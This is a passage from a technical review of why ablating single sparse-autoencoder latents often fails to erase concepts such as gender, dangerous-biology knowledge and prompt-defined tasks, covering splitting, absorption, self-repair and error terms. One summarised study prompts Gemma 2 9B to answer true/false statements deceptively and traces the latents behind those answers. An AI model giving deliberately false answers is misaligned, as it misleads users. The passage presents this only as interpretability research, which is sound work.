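*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines splitting by the inputs on which latents fire. The narrow latents together fire on approximately the same inputs as the broad latent, and few inputs activate more than one narrow latent.

Narrow labels usually reveal a split, but the label "starts with S" doesn't reveal that the latent misses "short". Labels are less useful for a pair like latents 41902 and 46571. "Definite article" and "possessive" are both accurate, but a researcher has to compare the decoder directions to learn that the two latents have similar outputs.

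The k-sparse probe, with its threshold of 0.03 for the rise in F1, also separates splitting from absorption partly by how many tokens each latent covers. Suppose one latent covers 40% of a letter's tokens and thirty others cover 2% each, with no overlaps or errors. Under the set-based definition, this is splitting, because the 31 latents together cover the letter. But adding any one of the thirty raises F1 by only about 0.02, so the probe stops at one main latent. The absorption rate would then count the other thirty latents' tokens as absorbed wherever ablating their latent has a large enough effect. Whether this is called splitting or absorption, the researcher needs to ablate all 31 latents.

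Splitting and absorption can affect the same letter. Latents 7112 and 7657 divide L by case, but each may still fail to activate on particular words, where a more specific latent writes the L direction. A researcher who has found both latents still has to check them against a list of words that start with L.

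## Removing gender, subject knowledge or a task: how many latents it takes

Researchers can check a first-letter ablation against a list of every token that starts with the letter, but they have no such list for gender, knowledge of biology, or the ability to continue a pattern set earlier in a prompt. Studies of these concepts therefore measure whether a behaviour disappears. Most remove a whole set of latents at once, and few report what any one latent does alone.

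### Gender in a profession classifier

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used latents to remove gender from a classifier, using a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). The classifier uses Pythia-70M's activations on a short professional biography to classify the person as a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

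The classifier had mostly learned gender. On the test biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. The researchers then

1. estimated how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's log-probability for the correct label, and kept the 67 latents with the largest effects,
2. read the text on which each of these latents fires most strongly, looked at the tokens whose probability changes most when it is ablated, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession (for example, latents that promote female-associated words in biographies of women),
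3. zero-ablated all 55 together, and
4. as an optional last step, trained the edited classifier further on the original biographies.

The table gives the results on the balanced test set, in percent. The last column is the accuracy on profession for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
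| 55 latents ablated, chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with the gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies, nothing ablated | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablating the 55 latents brought the classifier's match with gender close to the 50% expected by chance. Further training gave stronger evidence that little gender information remained. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training biographies, so the classifier could have gone back to using it. Instead, its match with gender fell a little more, and its accuracy on profession reached that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

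The comparison with neurons shows that latents are a better unit for this edit, but it lacks a control with random latents. The set chosen with the gender labels is a weak check on the human judgments. Each set contains 55 of the same 67 latents, so they share at least 43, and similar results were likely however well the researchers had judged. Each set has at most 12 latents that the other lacks, yet accuracy for the worst group differs by 13 points. A few latents can evidently matter a lot, but the table only has results for whole sets, so it doesn't show which ones.

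The number 55 also overstates how finely any one SAE divides gender. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one on the token embeddings and three for each of the model's six layers, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) The same information can pass through several of these places, and a latent in each counts separately. If the 55 latents were spread evenly, each SAE would contain about three.

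Subject-verb agreement, a narrower behaviour, took far fewer latents to remove. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's performance on it by ablating only a few nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons for the same result. A node is either a latent at one position in the sentence or an SAE error term, but the result held when they left all error terms in place. They ablated nodes by setting them to their average values instead of zero. The sentences followed fixed patterns such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the model had to distinguish only singular from plural. Biographies vary much more, which gives an SAE more contexts to divide among different latents.

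### Sets of 5 to 500 latents

SHIFT depends on a person reading every latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the method and made it a test of SAEs. In one experiment on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers took the 50 latents with the largest effects on the unwanted signal and had a language model filter them for interpretability. Scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, and a much faster method without a language model was a good proxy for the original.

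SAEBench adopted the fast method under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. As in SHIFT, a classifier learns from data in which an unwanted signal always agrees with the wanted one. The unwanted signal is gender in biographies, with pairs such as surgeon and psychologist, and sentiment in product reviews, with pairs such as books and CDs. The software trains a separate probe on the unwanted signal, ranks latents by their estimated contribution to that probe, and zero-ablates the top k. The score is

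(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the classifier's accuracy on the wanted signal before the ablation, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on the wanted signal directly. By this formula, the 55 latents in SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The labels are no longer used to choose the latents. A high score shows that a small set of latents contains most of the signal, but someone searching the labels might not find that set.

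Targeted Probe Perturbation extends the idea to topics and professions, without needing a pair of entangled signals. Its classes include accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and five categories of product, such as musical instruments. The software trains one probe for each class, finds the k latents that contribute most to each probe, and ablates each set in turn. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after the ablation of the latents for class i. The score is the average drop on the probe's own class minus the average drop on the others:

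mean over i = j of (A_j − A_ij) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij)

Karvonen and colleagues print both differences with the terms in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative, although they describe a high score as better. Suppose ablating 20 latents for "dentist" lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe from 95% to 75% and that of every other probe by one percentage point. If the results are the same for the other classes, the score is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

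The other classes serve as the control, but a single score can't distinguish two kinds of failure. A score of 0.05 can mean that the ablation barely weakened the target class and left the others unchanged, as expected if the set missed most of the latents for a split concept. It can also mean that the target class lost 30 points and the others lost 25, because they share latents.

The smallest set in either test has five latents, so neither gives a single-latent result. The differences between SAE designs were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, which is more than anyone could reasonably inspect by hand. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results because it was practical for manual analysis, so that number isn't an estimate of how many latents a concept such as gender occupies.

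For most SAE designs, the Spurious Correlation Removal score at a fixed k fell as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The paper's text names them as the only exception, but according to a caption, ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, scores on both tests got worse as width rose from 16,000 to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to splitting, which leaves the top 20 latents of a wide SAE with a smaller part of the concept.

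They considered whether scores fell because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger SAE, but rejected this because scores also fell with width at other values of k. However, each of those comparisons used the same k for both widths. Keeping the fraction constant would mean comparing, for example, 20 latents out of 16,000 with 80 out of 65,000. The two explanations may also be the same. If a concept kept the same few latents in both SAEs, the total number of latents wouldn't matter, so needing more latents in the wider SAE would itself be a sign of splitting or absorption.

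Targeted Probe Perturbation relies on probes, and Chanin's audit found it noisy. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored higher on the test than SAEs trained on the real model. They caution against comparing the two scores, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. Still, a good score can't by itself show that the ablated latents match features the model has learned. On Spurious Correlation Removal, SAEs trained on the real model scored much higher, as expected.

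*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) supports the splitting explanation without ablating anything. It scores SAEs on known concepts in four ways. Informativeness measures whether the latents contain the concept at all, and explicitness measures how easily it can be read from them. Disentanglement is high if each latent responds to one concept, and completeness is high if each concept is confined to one latent. The SAEs did well on the first three measures and poorly on completeness, which the researchers took as a sign of widespread splitting. A latent in such an SAE can respond only to its labeled concept and still be one of many latents for that concept. Ablating it would do little damage to other concepts and remove only part of its own.

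### Knowledge of biology

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) is one of the few papers that report an effect for single latents. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two small chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy dataset (WMDP). Intervening on a single biology-related latent could make a model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology.

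This result required scaling the latent's activation to a negative value, because the researchers found zero-ablation ineffective. Editing several latents at once removed knowledge of several topics, but the unwanted side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method.

A little arithmetic shows why a negative value can succeed where zero fails. If a latent fires at f_i and the researcher sets it to −c, the activation vector becomes

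a − (f_i + c) d_i

Suppose three latents each write 2 units along nearly the same direction, for a total of 6. Zeroing one leaves 4, which may be enough for the model to answer. Setting it to −4 leaves 0, because this cancels what the other two write. Setting it to −50 leaves −46, which is far outside the normal range and might disrupt the model's processing of the passage, whatever the latent represents. So even if setting one latent to a negative value removes the knowledge, that doesn't show that this latent alone carries it.

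The edit also misses some tokens, because Farrell and colleagues changed a latent only where it was active. The negative value can make up for other latents that fire on the same token, but not for the exceptions that absorption creates, where the general latent is inactive. However, a biology question contains many tokens, and the latent may need to fire on only one of them for the edit to affect the answer.

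SAEBench turned the method into a benchmark, with sets of 10 or 20 latents and values from −25 to −200. Its procedure

1. discards latents that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text, with a limit of 0.1% or 1%,
2. ranks the rest by how often they fire on text about dangerous biology and takes the top 10 or 20,
3. sets each of them to the negative value wherever it fires, and
4. among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects such as geography above 99%, reports the lowest accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

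The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly in every order of the answer options, which filters out lucky guesses. Step 2 favours latents that fire on much of the biology text. A latent for a single pathogen or technique would rank low even if it represented the general concept on that name, as latent 1085 represents the first letter S on "short".

The effect depended heavily on the layer. Earlier layers worked best, and the SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B scored near zero at every width. As with spelling, the model may have copied the information to other tokens by the later layers, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test for this. They also used only one set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B lacked the knowledge to score well on most other unlearning tests.

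Later work kept the negative values but chose latents differently. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B. It compared dangerous biology with harmless biology instead of general text, and discarded latents that fired above a limit such as 0.01% on the harmless text. This excludes latents for biology as a whole and favours latents for the dangerous topics. The researchers also tried variations on the clamping rule and concluded, as the title says, that the method works. This doesn't overturn the finding about zero-ablation, since clamping is a different edit.

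*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) studied image generators and found that different concepts overlapped substantially in an SAE's latents, so suppressing the latents for one concept could harm others the researchers wanted to keep. The study added a term to SAE training that pulls together the latent activations of images with the same concept and pushes apart those of different concepts, with the aim of removing, for example, dogs in a cartoon style while keeping dogs in an ink style. If the overlap is similar in language models, a researcher who ablates more latents until a concept is gone will also remove parts of related concepts.

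### Tasks defined in the prompt

The clearest recent evidence for zero-ablation comes from tasks that a model works out from its prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a study from July 2026, used four of them with Gemma 2 2B:

- In sequence copying, a series of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- In word classification, the prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary words, and the model must find the relevant words among distractors and give their label.
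- In rule completion, the prompt states rules about invented categories, and the model must apply one to a new name.
- In translation, a few solved examples set the languages, and the model must translate another word.

The researchers built 50,000 prompts for each task and kept only those the model answered correctly, so its accuracy before ablation was 100%. They then selected latents that met two conditions. A latent had to be active at the last token of at least 90% of all prompts. It also had to be active on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the groups that shared a template or set of rules. Between 4 and 78 latents met both conditions for each task and SAE.

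They ablated each set jointly at the last token, after layer 12, and did the same with 20 matched control sets of the same size. The table shows the number of latents removed, the accuracy afterwards and, in brackets, the average accuracy for the control sets, all for SAEs with 65,536 latents.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 5 latents: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 latents: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 latents: 64.3% (95.8%) |
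| Word classification | 25 latents: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 latents: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 latents: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 78 latents: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 latents: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 latents: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27 latents: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 latents: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 latents: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 4.3 to 82.1 points, and always by more than in the controls. The controls are needed because removing similarly active latents with no known connection to the task also lowered accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. In the weakest case, copying with the ReLU SAE, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, only 2.6 more than in the controls. That difference is about six times the standard deviation of the control results, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for latents that were active on nearly every prompt.

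Ablating larger sets of latents didn't have larger effects. On rule completion, ablating 78 latents of the ReLU SAE reduced performance by 28.7 points, while ablating 20 latents of the Matryoshka SAE reduced it by 82.1. The selection rule may explain part of the difference. It selects only latents that fire on nearly all prompts, so if an SAE splits a task among latents that each fire on some of the prompts, the rule will miss all of them. The ReLU SAE may split these tasks more, or leave more of the relevant information in its error term, which the ablation keeps. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

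A fall in accuracy also isn't enough to identify which step of the task failed. A latent that fires at the end of nearly every prompt could represent something simpler than copying or applying a rule, such as a prediction that a one-word answer comes next. Controls with similar activity make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because an equally active control latent can represent something else.

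The researchers warn that their results don't show that every selected latent is necessary. They report accuracy only after ablating whole sets. Ablating nine latents cut word classification accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, but one of them might account for nearly all of the fall, or several might each be enough to keep accuracy high. Ablating each latent alone, then each group of eight, would distinguish these cases with 18 more ablations. If ablating one latent alone causes most of the fall, that latent matters most. If no single ablation lowers accuracy much, and accuracy stays high after ablating any eight, the latents can replace each other.

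The sets for different tasks overlap. The study measured overlap as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. In the TopK SAE, the overlap between the sets for copying (5 latents) and word classification (9 latents) was 0.40, which means they share 4 latents. Removing the word-classification set therefore also removes 4 of the 5 latents chosen for copying, so the edit is probably not specific to one task. Overlap was lower in the ReLU SAE, at 0.13 or less.

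The numbers are very different for a fact the model has memorised. The same study used SAEBench's test for the country of a city, which copies latent values from one city to another instead of ablating latents. For example, it copies values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. An optimisation procedure chose 12,900 latents to copy in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. None of these were among the latents selected for the four tasks.

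Despite these counts, changing the country of Paris need not take thousands of latents, because only a small fraction of an SAE's latents are active on any one word, and copying an activation of zero onto another zero changes nothing. Many of the selected latents were also rarely active. In the TopK SAE, only 1,167 of them were active in at least eight of the contexts studied. The total may be large because the set has to work for many cities. A latent for one city may also encode its country, much as a latent for "short" encodes the first letter S, and a general edit then needs the latents of every city. By contrast, the sets of task latents are small by design, because the selection rule accepts only latents that fire on nearly every prompt.

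The study did ablate latents one at a time, but to compare how removing the same active latent changed the logits of all tokens in different contexts, not to measure accuracy. Few latents had a consistent effect in one direction. For the task latents, the changes were mostly scattered, which makes sense for a latent involved in copying, since the word to be copied is different each time. A test that tracks the logit of one fixed token could therefore find almost no average effect for a latent that matters on every prompt. Measuring accuracy avoids this problem because each prompt is scored against its own correct answer.

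### A check on single latents in a persona study

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied which latents distinguish a chatbot's default assistant from the characters it plays and the characters in stories it writes. They used Gemma 3 4B, a newer Google model, and SAEs with 65,000 latents at three layers. When they strengthened one latent at layer 9, a role-played character behaved like an assistant and repeatedly offered help.

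Before choosing a method, they tried ablation, but removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They explain that other latents may carry the same information, and that the model can recover it from other tokens, which have their own active latents. They concluded that ablation understates a latent's role and used steering for the rest of the study.

The check is weak evidence on its own. The researchers describe it as preliminary and don't report the number of latents, any measure of the effect or a control. They didn't ablate the latents jointly, which would have tested whether splitting was the cause. But the result is consistent with Farrell and colleagues' finding that zeroing biology latents did little, and it comes from a newer model and a very different kind of concept.

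The researchers also allowed for splitting when they selected latents. They required a latent to fire at a given position in at least 40% of the samples, because they assumed that SAEs divide a concept among about 2.5 latents, each firing on about 1/2.5 of the samples. The figure of 2.5 comes from earlier measurements with k-sparse probes, which found averages of about 1.5 to 3 latents, and nobody had measured the number for the SAEs in this study. It is probably too low for the number of latents an ablation would have to remove, because such probes can miss dozens of latents that each cover a few tokens, as with first letters.

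Steering can work even when other latents carry the same concept. Danilov and colleagues added each latent's decoder direction to every token, scaled to twice the latent's highest observed activation, and separately subtracted it. They sampled three outputs per prompt for each sign, using 12 prompts, and asked a language model to describe the change across the 72 outputs. A latent passed if the effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs for two or more of the six combinations of prompt type and sign.

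Steering has the opposite weakness. Of 50 random directions put through the same procedure at each layer, 36 passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a latent has a particular role in the model. The kind of effect was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear, consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents. None of the random directions brought out the assistant, but 8 latents did at layer 9, 5 at layer 17 and 2 at layer 22.

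## Other reasons why ablating one latent can fail

Danilov and colleagues attributed their failed ablations to duplicate information in other latents and recovery from other tokens, neither of which requires absorption or splitting. A behaviour can also survive ablation because later layers make up for the loss, because the SAE failed to reconstruct the information, or because the latent never influenced the output. A single failed ablation is compatible with all of these causes, so researchers need further tests to identify the right one.

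### Latents that fire together

If two latents fire on the same token and write similar directions, ablating either one can fail because the other preserves enough of the concept. Many of Zhang and Wang's pairs overlapped in this way.

To detect such backups, a researcher can compare the joint effect with the single ones:

R = |effect of ablating the whole set| / Σ_i |effect of ablating latent i alone|

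The invented values below are for one token, on which losing the concept completely lowers the metric m by 6.

| Situation | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent supplies half | −3 | −3 | −6 | 1 |
| Either latent is nearly enough | −0.5 | −0.5 | −6 | 6 |
| The model needs both | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0.5 |
| A is silent and B has absorbed its direction | 0 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

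When either latent alone is nearly enough, ablating only one has little effect and R is far above 1. After full absorption, R is exactly 1 because one latent produces the whole effect on that token.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured this ratio in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. An earlier study by Kendiukhov had found a median ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs of latents from the same biological pathway, such as cell division. The new study ablated eight groups of three latents in 200 cells each. The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven groups from a single pathway. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of the 5,000 cases in which the ablations affected a downstream latent.

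Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and concludes that each latent holds a sufficient copy of the pathway's information, but the ablation results suggest otherwise. If one copy were sufficient, removing one latent would have little effect and the ratio would be above 1. With a ratio of 0.74, ablating either of two equally important latents alone would cause 68% of the joint effect, so single ablations would work fairly well. Also, if any one of three latents were sufficient, ablating the third after the other two would cause most of the damage, but in most groups it added almost nothing.

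The study's design allows simpler explanations for a ratio below 1. Each group has one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, and the study measured their effects on latents at layer 17. Ablating the latent at layer 0 may already switch off the other two, and a latent at layer 17 that has fallen to zero cannot fall further. The study also did not measure how these joint ablations changed the model's predictions.

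*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested how much latents interact by ablating sets of them in four language models and comparing the results with estimates from the gradient. The two can differ because latents interact, or because the model responds nonlinearly to each latent on its own. The researchers had specified in advance that interactions should explain more than half of the difference in at least three models, but this held only in Gemma 2 9B.

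*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether the effects of steering single latents predict the effect of steering them together. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, adding up the single effects left a residual of 0.64, and including a term for each pair of latents reduced it to 0.39. Interactions between latents therefore mattered a good deal there, though the residual doesn't show whether the combined effects were larger or smaller than the sums. Choosing an SAE with better reconstruction would probably not improve the predictions, because across six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to errors in the predicted sign of the effect (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01).

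### Compensation in later layers

A latent can fire and contribute to the answer but still look unimportant in an ablation test, because later layers compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, after finding it between the layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. It is also called self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. Several attention heads copy this name to the output. When the researchers removed the main ones, the contribution of known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of matched random heads barely changed. The logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also kept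 the backup heads from responding, the repair disappeared.

These results are for attention heads, so the numbers don't carry over to SAE latents, but they do show why joint ablation does not solve this problem. Removing the main heads together reduced the margin by only 11%, because the ablated set did not include the backup heads.

Self-repair has causes besides backup heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales activation vectors to a standard length. If a vector has length 10 and an ablation removes a part of length 6 perpendicular to the rest, the remainder has length 8, and rescaling makes everything left in it 25% larger than it would be without the ablation. They attributed another part to a small number of neurons, which they called anti-erasure neurons. Late MLP layers normally suppress the leading token, and they suppress it less when the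 token loses support.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair occurs only because ablating a latent also removes the opposition it triggered. Suppose a latent raises the logit of S by 6, and a later component cancels two thirds of that increase, lowering the logit by 4, so that S gains 2. Ablating the latent removes both the 6 and the −4, so the logit falls by only 2. Nothing has repaired the loss, but a researcher who knows that the latent writes 6 will find the measured effect surprisingly small. Such opposition may be common. The paper cites Oskin's work on 18 models, in which contributions against the predicted token outweighed those in its favour by a median factor of seven.

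A researcher can test for compensation by comparing the model's prediction just after the ablation with its final prediction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this for ablations of whole layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Some ablations caused a large immediate drop that later layers almost completely reversed. But one of the models, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from ablations of early layers.

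Another test freezes later components at their values from the original run so that they cannot respond to the ablation. If the ablation then has a large effect, compensation was hiding it. This works best at the token where the model gives its answer. For "short", later attention heads have to carry information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and freezing all of them would block the effect of any ablation, so the researcher would have to freeze only the suspected backups.

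Ablation tests also need to control for the size of the edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks in an image model with making meaningless edits of the same size at the same positions. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the change. The equivalent control for a latent is to subtract a random vector of the same length at the same token.

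Compensation does not always hide an effect, as the large fall in m after the ablation of latent 1085 shows.

### Information in the SAE error term

Because zero-ablation keeps the SAE error term, any part of the concept in that term survives even a joint ablation. For a probe direction p, the activation vector's component along p splits into three parts:

a · p = b_dec · p + Σ_i f_i (d_i · p) + ε · p

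Suppose the total is 10, of which the bias supplies 1, the latents 6 and the error term 3. Ablating every active latent would leave the 4 from the bias and the error term, which may be enough for the model to give its usual answer. A researcher might then search for a missing absorbing latent even though there isn't one.

Error terms can be large even when an SAE seems to reconstruct activations almost perfectly. In many models, most of the variance lies along the first principal component, which a few extremely large activations dominate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that component unexplained. Across the models in the study, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The paper also cites a finding by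 Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activation vector can predict much of the error. The error is therefore partly systematic, which makes it more plausible that the error term contains concepts but doesn't show that it contains any particular one.

None of these figures measures how much of a behaviour survives through the error term, and the amount probably varies between behaviours. Marks and colleagues eliminated subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M while leaving all error terms in place, so those terms did not hold enough information to sustain it. The same reasoning applies to the word classification result in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.

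When a joint ablation fails, the researcher can repeat it with the error term ε replaced by ε − (ε · p) p, which removes only the concept's direction p from that term. If the behaviour disappears only after this second edit, it depended on that part of the error term. Dropping the whole error term is a cruder test, and the researcher has to compare the result with a run that uses only the SAE's reconstruction and ablates no latents.

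The projection test depends on the probe. If the model uses a somewhat different direction from the one the probe learned, some of the information will remain in the error term after the edit.

### Information at another token or layer

Ablating a latent at one token cannot remove information stored at another. In many tasks, researchers look for latents at the final token, where the model produces its answer, but the relevant latents may fire only on earlier words.

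Guo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and completing the sentences about Mary and John. They used a statistical method to select latents that seemed important for each task. For each selected latent, they estimated how much zeroing it at every token except the first would change the answer's log-probability, and they trained a probe that read only the final token.

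The estimated effect was above a small threshold in 548 combinations of latent and task. In 213 of these (39%), the latent never fired at the final token, so the probe predicted no effect, and ablating the latent only at that token would have had none. Most of the 213 came from Gemma 2 9B (130) and Gemma 2 2B (67), which also supplied most of the 548.

The threshold was low, at 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, so some of the 548 effects may be too small to matter. The effects were also estimated from gradients, but in a separate check these estimates had the right sign in 91 to 97% of the single-latent ablations that changed the output, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe's predictions.

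Averaging the probe's input over all prompt tokens cut the share of latents whose ablation the probe could not detect from 9 to 53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%. But the new probes still overstated the effects. On average across tasks, the typical estimated effect was 6 to 30% of the probe's prediction. Finding the right token therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent matters there.

A direct test is to ablate the same latent at one position and then at all of them. Sharma (2026) did this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, using an aircraft image classifier that divides each image into a grid of 49 positions. Sharma zeroed a latent, such as one for landing gear or cockpits, either where it fired most strongly or at all 49 positions, with a random latent as a control. Only an averaging step and the classifier's final layers come after this edit,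 so the network has little room to compensate. If a latent fires equally at seven positions, ablating it at one removes only a seventh of its contribution to the average. Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several regions and several latents.

Sharma ran these ablations only on the 50 image patches that activated each latent most, so the test excluded any image that shows landing gear but doesn't activate the latent.

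An ablation can fail because of the layer chosen, just as it can because of the token. An SAE trained on the output of one MLP reconstructs only what that MLP adds, so ablating one of its latents leaves in place whatever earlier layers have written in the same direction. An SAE trained on the residual stream also covers what earlier layers wrote, but the model may already have copied the information elsewhere, as it does with first letters around layer 18. Repeating the ablation at several layers, and at all tokens in each, shows whether the choice of layer or token caused the failure.

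### Latents that track a concept without driving the output

A latent can fire on the right inputs and align with the probe even if the model doesn't use it for the behaviour under study. For example, a model might represent whether a statement is true while writing an answer that depends on something else.

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested this with Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which the researchers told to answer True or False deceptively when given factual statements. They ranked the latents of a layer 20 SAE by alignment with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False was to each latent. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give two or three.

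The researchers then ablated sets of equal size. Ablating 16 latents from the top of both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 such latents flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The probe's output showed the opposite pattern, with a relative change of 0.24 when the researchers ablated the probe-only latents and 0.05 when they ablated the shared ones. Someone who checked the ablation with the probe alone would conclude that the probe-only latents mattered more, even though ablating them flipped fewer answers.

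The probe-only latents had some effect, flipping six times as many answers as random latents. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed, with the shared ones flipping 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. The probe ranking ignored how strongly a latent fires, so some of its latents may not have fired on these prompts. A set of 16 latents that the researchers chose by taking activation into account flipped 17.6%. The experiment therefore supports a difference in degree between tracking and driving. It tested only sets of five or more latents, so it doesn't show what any single latent does.

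Ablating about 96 shared latents flipped the largest share of answers. Ablating more flipped a smaller share, because the additional latents pushed the answer in the other direction. A large joint ablation can thus appear to fail because its effects cancel.

Guo and colleagues give an example with single latents. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that the selection method ranked first barely changed this probability. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large, so that latent had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". The researchers chose the example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

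A researcher can test whether the concept's direction drives the output by subtracting the activation vector's whole component along the probe direction, including the part in the error term, at every token. If the behaviour persists and compensation doesn't explain it, the model probably doesn't rely on that direction for the behaviour. It may still use a related direction that the probe missed.

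### Telling the explanations apart

The table describes a token on which the behaviour survived the ablation of the main latent. "Joint ablation" means ablating, at that token and layer, all the latents known to carry the probe direction. More than one explanation can apply at once. For example, a latent may be absorbed on a word while the error term also carries part of the information about the word's first letter. Joint ablation would then weaken the behaviour without removing it.

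| Explanation | Does the main latent fire? | Does another latent carry the probe direction? | Does joint ablation succeed? | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | No, or weakly | Yes | Yes | The other latent's label is more specific, and the main latent's label gives no hint of the exception |
| Splitting | No | Yes | Yes | Each latent covers a context of its own |
| Latents that fire together | Yes | Yes | Yes | R is well above 1 |
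| Compensation in later layers | Yes | Possibly | No | The effect appears when the backups can't respond |
| Information in the error term | Possibly | No, or too little | No | The behaviour disappears after the researcher also removes the direction from the error term |
| Information at another token or layer | Possibly | Possibly | No | Ablating at all tokens, or at another layer, succeeds |
| Tracking without driving | Yes | Possibly | No | Removing the whole probe direction changes the probe's output but not the behaviour |

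## Choosing the latents to ablate together, and what it costs

Joint ablation can tell these explanations apart only if the researcher ablates the right latents. If the ablated group leaves out an absorbing latent, the behaviour survives, and the researcher may wrongly attribute it to the error term or the later layers. If the group is too large, the ablation removes many other behaviours as well.

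### Groups built from a probe

Chanin and colleagues ran k-sparse probes for each letter, with k from 1 to 15. This method finds large splits, such as the two latents for L, but misses latents that cover a single word, such as latent 1085.

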